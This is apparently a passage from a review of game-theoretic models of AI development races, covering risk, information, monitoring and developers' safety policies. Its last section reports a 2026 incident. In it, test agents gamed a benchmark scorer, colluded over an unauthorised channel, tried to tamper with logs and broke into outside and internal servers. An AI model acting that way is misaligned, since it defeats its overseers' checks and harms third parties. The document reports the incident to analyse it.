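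**Table 4. Risk of disaster when *µ* = 2**

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These percentages are useful for comparing one kind of race with another, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI. Halving enmity cuts the risk by about a third when five teams know their capabilities, and by two thirds when they don't. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects, which also reduces the number of teams.

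Fewer teams usually means less risk, but adding teams can reduce risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In a large field, a weak team is then unlikely to win by taking risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the usual rule in a different way. Firms in the model divide a budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may make the race safer when there are few firms, because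 each can spend more on both safety and capability. A government that restricted chips in such a market could therefore make the surviving firms less careful.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The most surprising result in Table 4 is that risk rises from left to right, as teams know more. Bostrom calls the harm that true information can do by becoming known an information hazard. In the two-team case with an enmity of 1, teams that know nothing are already completely safe, so information can only make them less careful. A team has a reason to take more risks if it learns that it is weak, or if it is ahead and learns that its rival is close.

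A race is usually riskier when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. If they know only their own, a reckless winner is likely only when every team is weak, but if they know everyone's, one is likely whenever the top two are close. As skill becomes more important, it becomes rare for every team to be weak much faster than it becomes rare for the top two to be close. With five teams and an already large *µ*, doubling *µ* cuts the risk to about a 32nd if teams know only their own capability, but only to about half if they know everyone's.

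At lower enmity the order can reverse, so that knowing both teams' capabilities lowers the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know both. A team that minds losing less will let a fairly careful leader win, and a leader that can see it is half a point ahead can take every precaution. Without that information, a weak team that is well ahead doesn't know it and still takes risks.

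This complicates the case for transparency as a safety policy. Governments and researchers want developers to publish what their models can do so that others can prepare, but in the 2013 model, close rivals rush when they have exactly this information. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging teams to share more when skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep their knowledge private otherwise. They also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

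A developer can disclose its precautions without disclosing its capabilities, so the tension is smaller than it looks. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies share less about their models' risks than about the models' capabilities, with a score of only 32% on risks. Just three companies, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. Developers could also report capabilities in confidence to a regulator, which would help the government prepare without revealing their progress to rivals.

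### Adding luck

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-state version of that model. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the 2013 model.

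A larger role for luck makes races safer in most of the cases examined, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning. It also limits the information hazard. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, publicly known capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer, since states that are far apart in capability can see that they needn't compete so hard. Knowing no one's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

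Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be low when a field is new and nobody knows what will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. By that standard, the AI frontier looks fairly decisive today. The three leading companies are close together, and their published scores show it. If the model is right, openness about capabilities is most likely to do harm in this situation. But outsiders don't see the companies' unreleased models, so the race is only partly public.

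Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate their model with Cold War history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. Credible information about the real numbers might have prevented that race. By contrast, the public launch of the satellite Sputnik started a race between two close rivals. The researchers picked one case to illustrate each combination of secrecy and gap between rivals, so the history doesn't test the model. Building more missiles is also different from taking fewer precautions.

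The other change, which lets the loser's tests cause a disaster too, makes races more dangerous. A state's own precautions then protect it from only part of the risk, so each state takes fewer of them. This assumption seems closer to AI than the 2013 one, since a developer in second place can also lose control of a system.

### When rules help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers copy whoever has been doing well, rather than calculating their best choice. It uses evolutionary game theory, which tracks which strategies spread through a population.

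In the modeled race, careless developers avoid the cost of taking care and move *v* times as fast as careful ones. But with probability *p*, they suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. An inspector may also catch them in any round, and they then earn nothing for that round. Some developers are always careful, some never are, and others start out careful and then copy their opponent's last move.

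When the final prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*. A pair of careless developers collects the prize *v* times as fast as a careful pair, but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would do better by being careful if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But careful developers also meet careless rivals, who take the whole prize, so carefulness spreads by imitation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

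If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off with care, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and his co-authors find that regulation would do harm by delaying benefits that outweigh the risk. Adding developers who copy their opponent's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games, doesn't change these thresholds. Adding more competitors widens the range in which regulation helps, because a single careless team is enough to win the race.

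When the prize is far off, careful developers do well and caution spreads more easily. Caution can even spread too far. If setbacks are fairly unlikely, encouraging developers to take more risks leads to better outcomes in the model.

The case against regulation in these results depends on whose losses count. Han and his co-authors measure welfare as the average payoff to the developers. They also test a version in which a setback hurts the other competitors, and the results for a short race still hold. But if a disaster killed people who had no stake in the race, carelessness would do more harm than good even if the probability of disaster were much lower than 33%.

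*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race with 338 people recruited online. The players in each pair chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more each round, but they raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

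The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people did not. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker, despite the paper's title, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The setbacks in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they endanger everyone.

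### When safety research backfires

How much care developers take can also depend on how dangerous a technology is to begin with. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

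Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger of each deployment but also makes states more willing to deploy it. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if the chance of disaster per deployment is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind holds off, and above 20% both do. A breakthrough that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful version every time, raising the overall risk of disaster.

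Safety research can still help. If states are so hostile that they would deploy the dangerous version anyway, any improvement helps. A large enough improvement helps too, because once both states deploy at every stage, making the technology safer can't lead them to deploy more. The worry is a partial fix that leads cautious rivals to go ahead. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a result until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

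*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. This happens when enmity is high and the state that is behind has a reasonable chance of winning by deploying what it has. If that state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. But a state that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, doesn't deploy unless it catches up, so a close race is then more dangerous. In the 2013 model with public information, a narrower lead always means less care. The results differ because *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets states wait and learn.

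### What the models leave out

The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu reduce a race to one score, though a real developer can be ahead in coding and behind in biology. Both models also fix capability in advance, so a developer can move up only by taking less care. Real developers can also buy chips or hire people, so the models probably exaggerate the temptation to take less care, at least for developers with plenty of money.

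Both models also end after one choice, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Patience and faster safety research both favour slowing down together. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarising related work, notes that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. This qualifies the information hazard, because although ignorance can keep teams careful in a one-off race, they need to see that the others are holding back in a long one.

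None of these models allows players to steal from each other. Emery-Xu and his co-authors leave spying to future work, although they note that it probably saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme a year or two. Stafford and his co-authors discuss what would happen if states could no longer keep secrets. Hostile rivals might become more careful once they were level, but states that had been too far behind to compete could join the race. A leader that expected to lose its lead would also have a reason to use it quickly.

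Finally, the models treat safety purely as a cost, but customers may be willing to pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of what it spends. The risks in Tsoy's model include toxic output, misinformation and malicious use. Customers can notice at least some of these and switch to a competitor. They have much less reason to pay extra to reduce a small chance of a catastrophe, because it would affect everyone, including customers of more careful companies.

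## Does the danger of catastrophe restrain a race?

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a disaster is never worse for a team than victory for its bitterest enemy. Losing control of a superintelligence could be much worse than defeat, because it could kill everyone, while a defeated country still has survivors. Researchers have recently built several models to test whether such a large danger would make rivals hold back. In most of them, restraint becomes stable once the danger is big enough, but in one, the size of the danger makes no difference.

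### When restraint becomes stable

A common argument against any agreement contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. States can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so each can threaten to retaliate. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in 2026 that building a superintelligence and firing it are the same act, which leaves the loser no chance to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence can't work unless each side puts the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

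In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher replies that nobody needs to retaliate if building alone is already a bad bet. Suppose that winning safely is worth *W*, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −*W*, a catastrophe is worth −*D*, and nothing changes if neither side builds. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control. A side that builds alone then gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average, which is negative if *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%, as Ash says. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

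Above the threshold, the race is a trust dilemma like the one in Table 2, as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had also argued. Each side still prefers to build if the other does, because the catastrophe is then just as likely if it holds back, and building gives it an even chance of winning. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust each side needs. With *q* at 20% and a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 44%. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the required probability would be 62%.

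Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research institute RAND, reach a similar result with a milder kind of restraint in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to finish receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

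If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, for example, this gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a trust dilemma if *c* is 3. To deter a country from accelerating in this case, the danger only has to outweigh the expected gain from accelerating, which is never more than half the advantage of finishing first. But if the rival accelerates, a country faces *c* whatever it does, so it accelerates too. A race between the two therefore remains an equilibrium however large *c* is.

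Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from their existing AI in the meantime. In the example with *c* = 1, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given round, restraint is stable only if a country earns at least 0.11 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the country has to earn at least 1 more. With *c* = 3, restraint can be stable even if a country earns less from it, by up to 0.11 per round when the chance is 10% and up to 1 when it is 50%. Believing that AGI is near therefore makes a prisoner's dilemma harder to escape, but makes restraint more robust in a trust dilemma.

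Danger is also only one of the pressures on countries in a race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, the two economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible only in the last version, where dangers such as misuse and misalignment accumulate. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play can sustain restraint if each country punishes the other for accelerating.

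### When one side is ahead

Real rivals are rarely level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this in a model of two states that each decide whether to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win, and its AI will be completely safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. The result depends on four variables:

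- **The capability gap** between the leader and the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage**, *W*. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *W*, so it gets nothing if *W* is 1.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, *C*, which can be far greater than the value of winning.
- **Technological uncertainty**, *σ*. The greater it is, the more luck decides who wins.

Roussel and colleagues find four strategic "worlds". In *safe harmony*, both states pause. In *preemption*, both race. In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In *trust*, the states face a trust dilemma. Table 5 shows the results of their formulas for a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1).

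**Table 5. The cost of catastrophe, *C*, at which each world occurs**

| | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even race | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Leader has a 90% chance if both choose alike | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | never | above 3.7 |

In the unequal race, the leader can pause and still win two times out of three when the laggard races. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If *C* is 3, two equal states could agree to pause, but a state that is far behind would refuse. If *C* is 5, the unequal race is safer because both states pause without needing to trust each other.

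A larger role for luck helps, as in Emery-Xu and his co-authors' model. Doubling *σ* lowers the two thresholds for an even race from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe shared by everyone deters nobody. Two states compete to deploy an AGI worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe. Otherwise both states lose *D*. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

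- (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* for the leader
- *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D* for the follower.

A state deploys when leading is better than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether the state leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice. The state therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But the leader's payoff is positive only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

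Suppose *π* is 85%, *S* is 0, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200. States deploy once the AGI is worth more than 12, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 47. The suicide region lies between these two values. If the AGI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 14.5 and the follower expects to lose 30, so each would rather lead. Doubling *D* to 400 raises the region's upper limit to 82 but leaves the lower limit at 12. The greater danger therefore doesn't deter any state from deploying, and it makes more of the deployments irrational for the world.

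Some people hope that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would persuade rivals to slow down. Tan expects it to have little effect, because it would mainly raise estimates of *D*, which cancels. But a disaster could also lower estimates of *π*, which doesn't cancel, since an AGI that fails is of no use to its owner. If *π* fell to 10% in the example, states would wait until the AGI was worth 100 instead of 12. So by Tan's formula, a warning shot could restrain a race by convincing leaders that their AI would probably fail, but not by convincing them that failure would be terrible.

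Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One is liability, a penalty for deploying an unsafe AGI. It doesn't cancel because it falls only on the state that deploys. The penalty would have to be 2*D* to make the leader as cautious as a planner who cared about both states. In practice, developers would deposit money in advance and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. However, the players in the model are sovereign states, and no authority could make them pay.

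The other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second matters less. In the example, the follower would have to get about 43% of the value for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. With equal shares, neither state would take on the burden of going first. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary gains from AI. But when the promise came due, the winner might be powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

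### What each side expects of the other

In Tan's model, a state achieves nothing by waiting, because its rival would still deploy at the same moment with the same risk. Tan's result depends on this, and Tan gives it as the reason for disagreeing with Abraham and colleagues, who model countries as choosing before the race begins.

A simplified example using Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk shows how much this matters. Suppose the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything, and a state that races alone is certain to win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If both states hold back, each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 0.5.

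**Table 6. Illustration: a state's expected payoff**

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Rival races: race too | Rival races: hold back | Rival holds back: race alone | Rival holds back: hold back too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −2.58 | −3.00 | −2.15 | 0.50 |

If the rival races, racing too is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C* and holding back is worth −0.15*C*, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is, as Tan's argument implies. If the rival holds back, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* and holding back is worth 0.5, so restraint is better once *C* is above about 2.3. This is the LessWrong essay's threshold on a different scale. Compared with the 0.5 that each state gets from joint restraint, winning is a gain of 0.5 and a catastrophe at the threshold is a loss of about 2.8, which is 5.7 times as much. The essay's formula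 gives the same ratio when *q* is 15%.

The danger cancels out of a state's decision only if the state is certain that its rival will race. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the state does better to hold back too when *p* is above 0.425/(0.15*C* + 0.075). That is 52% if *C* is 5, 14% if *C* is 20 and 3% if *C* is 100, so a larger catastrophe greatly reduces the trust a state needs to hold back. Tan's conclusion is therefore right for a special case, but it becomes less relevant as the danger grows, unless leaders are almost certain that their rivals will race.

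The illustration shares Roussel and colleagues' assumption that a pause makes AI perfectly safe. This assumption favors restraint, because if a pause left a 5% risk of catastrophe, the threshold for *C* would rise from 2.3 to 3.75.

In another respect it is too pessimistic, because it assumes that two racing states are no more dangerous than one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, each of two players can start a process of recursive self-improvement, which is worth 1 to that player and does expected damage *r* to both.

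If the damage adds up, a player who starts a process loses another *r*, whether or not the other player has started one. Both players then start if *r* is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1, whether or not they trust each other. In this case, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if *r* is between 0.5 and 1. If the second process adds no damage, the game is a trust dilemma whenever *r* is above 1. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these two cases. For example, if the second process does half as much extra damage as the first, each player should hold back whatever the other does once *r* is above 2.

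Conitzer compares the trust dilemma to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one tenant lights candles, the other might as well, because the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Conitzer finds it hard to see why sensible people would both end up lighting candles, except by habit. Perhaps both have always lit tiny candles, and they carry on when the shops suddenly sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect each other to push ahead simply because everyone did so when the technology was less dangerous.

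A developer that is clearly ahead has another reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses therefore reduces the danger immediately, and the follower can't raise the danger again until it catches up. When the risk is low, the two firms race, and when it is moderate, they may either race or slow down together. When the risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Tan's states are equally ready to deploy, so neither can delay the danger by pausing alone.

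### How leaders see the danger

Leaders act on their own estimates of the danger, and the models' results depend heavily on those estimates. In the illustration, if racing carries a 5% risk, restraint is better only when *C* is above 9. If the risk is 30%, *C* only has to be above 0.7.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys. Of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. The median estimate for extinction is often around 5%, while in an earlier survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These researchers estimated how AI would turn out overall, not how much danger racing adds, so 15% is little more than a reasonable guess.

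Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments and the public are taking the danger more seriously, which would bring a moratorium closer to being in each state's interest. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Later that year, the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI. Two of the research team work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter.

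This evidence is rather weak. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. Little of it concerns China, although the LessWrong essay mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI. Leaders may also now expect more from winning, which could weaken restraint, since in all these models restraint depends on how the danger compares with the prize.

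Decision-makers may weigh the danger of catastrophe against the rewards of winning differently from everyone else. Katja Grace argued in Time that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. A reader of the LessWrong essay adds that superintelligence might allow an ageing decision-maker to live almost indefinitely. Someone who believed that would accept a much higher risk than the public would.

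Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race. Suppose that in Tan's example a state thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Deploying first then reduces the expected damage by 20 (10% of 200), which is more than the cost of 10, so the state would deploy even if the AGI were otherwise worthless. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and attributes the reasoning behind it to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each rival can believe that it is the safest, but they can't all be right. If rivals think this way, a warning shot that made catastrophe look worse would make each of them hurry.

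### Whether rivals can observe restraint

In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. So even if the danger is great enough to make restraint stable, each side needs evidence that the other is holding back.

Monitoring can also make restraint stable in a prisoner's dilemma, if it is fast enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a condition that can be applied to Table 1. If a country secretly breaks an agreement and its rival finds out in time and starts racing as well, the country gets 1 instead of 5. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so the country does at least as well by keeping it if the rival has at least a 50% chance of finding out in time. If the rival has half as long to find out, it has to monitor twice as intensively to have the same chance. Monitoring is costly, so an agreement that needs too much of it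 is worse for both sides than racing. However good the monitoring is, both sides will race if each expects the other to.

The greater the danger, the longer firms can go without seeing each other's progress and still restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which firms see each other's progress only when they release new models. When the risk is low, they race no matter how open they are. When it is moderate, they can slow down together only if the delay between releases is short, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. When the risk is high enough, slowing down together remains an equilibrium however long the delay.

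Tan thinks monitoring would work best early in a race, when a state that can see its rival is years from deploying AGI can wait until its own AGI is safe enough to be worth deploying. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect. A state that learned its rival was about to deploy might release its own unfinished AGI first, because it would otherwise expect to lose everything. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, which would give the state that was behind a reason to wait.

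## Are developers and states really racing, and does it cost safety?

People who talk about "the AI race" tend to combine three claims: that developers move faster because their rivals do, that haste makes them less careful, and that the American and Chinese governments are trying to build superintelligence. The game-theoretic models also assume the first claim. But one claim can be true without the others, since a company could hurry and still take care, and a government could want to lead in AI without wanting superintelligence. There is good evidence that companies respond to each other, weaker evidence that this has made them careless, and little public evidence that either government is pursuing superintelligence as such.

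### Companies watching each other

Companies release models quickly, but that doesn't prove they are racing. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. AI now speeds up AI research, and even a company with no rivals would probably release models more often if it could build them faster. Better evidence of a race would show that a company would slow down if its rivals did.

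Anthropic has more or less acknowledged in writing that competition affects its safety commitments. In the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told Time, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do, so if only the careful ones paused, the least careful would set the pace and those who paused would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

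The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also includes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead**, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
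- **If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures**, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
- **If a competitor adopts a better safeguard** that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but doesn't commit to doing so. The 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors similarly predicts that when capabilities are public, the leader takes as much care as its lead allows.

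OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires, also has a clause that depends on what rivals do. In the 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

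One of those conditions is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk. OpenAI could therefore most easily justify relaxing its rules when the race was already at its worst. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions were met. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

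Both policies show that leading developers expect their rivals' behaviour to affect their own precautions. They don't show how much it already has, and a company that wants looser rules for other reasons has an interest in blaming its competitors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of carelessness at a frontier developer is the break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they find and exploit security flaws. The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models.

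*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during a six-day investigation at OpenAI. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days working together on ways to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, used an unauthorised message board. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish account of the findings, reports that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

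*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's own technical report, published in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

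OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. About a month before a security alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. Staff found the board after the alert, but those on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Two employees had warned top executives even earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which they worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

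That reply is the most direct public evidence that haste has reduced safety at a frontier developer, since staff pointed out a specific weakness and executives answered with a release date. It is weaker evidence of racing, because customers or investors can also create deadlines, and the published account of the emails doesn't mention a rival. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports the view of Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, that OpenAI's security was typical of a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. Saxe did blame rivalry, but he was judging from outside. OpenAI replied that it takes every security report seriously and has slowed some of its development work.

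Some of the causes had no clear connection with speed. Sabin describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were meant to use didn't work. Training sometimes rewarded them for this. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and got its reward. A developer with no competitors could easily make the same mistake, because it is hard to design a reward that an AI can earn only in the intended way.

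In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that commercial incentives can make such risks worse. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents involving all the major AI companies. These companies all face competition, but they also train their models in similar ways, so either could explain the incidents. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with a developer that has the same technology but no rivals, and no such developer exists.

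OpenAI would probably have caught the problem sooner if it had been in less of a hurry. It's reasonable to guess that it would have hurried less without Anthropic and Google close behind, but nobody has been able to check this.

### Different levels of care under the same pressure

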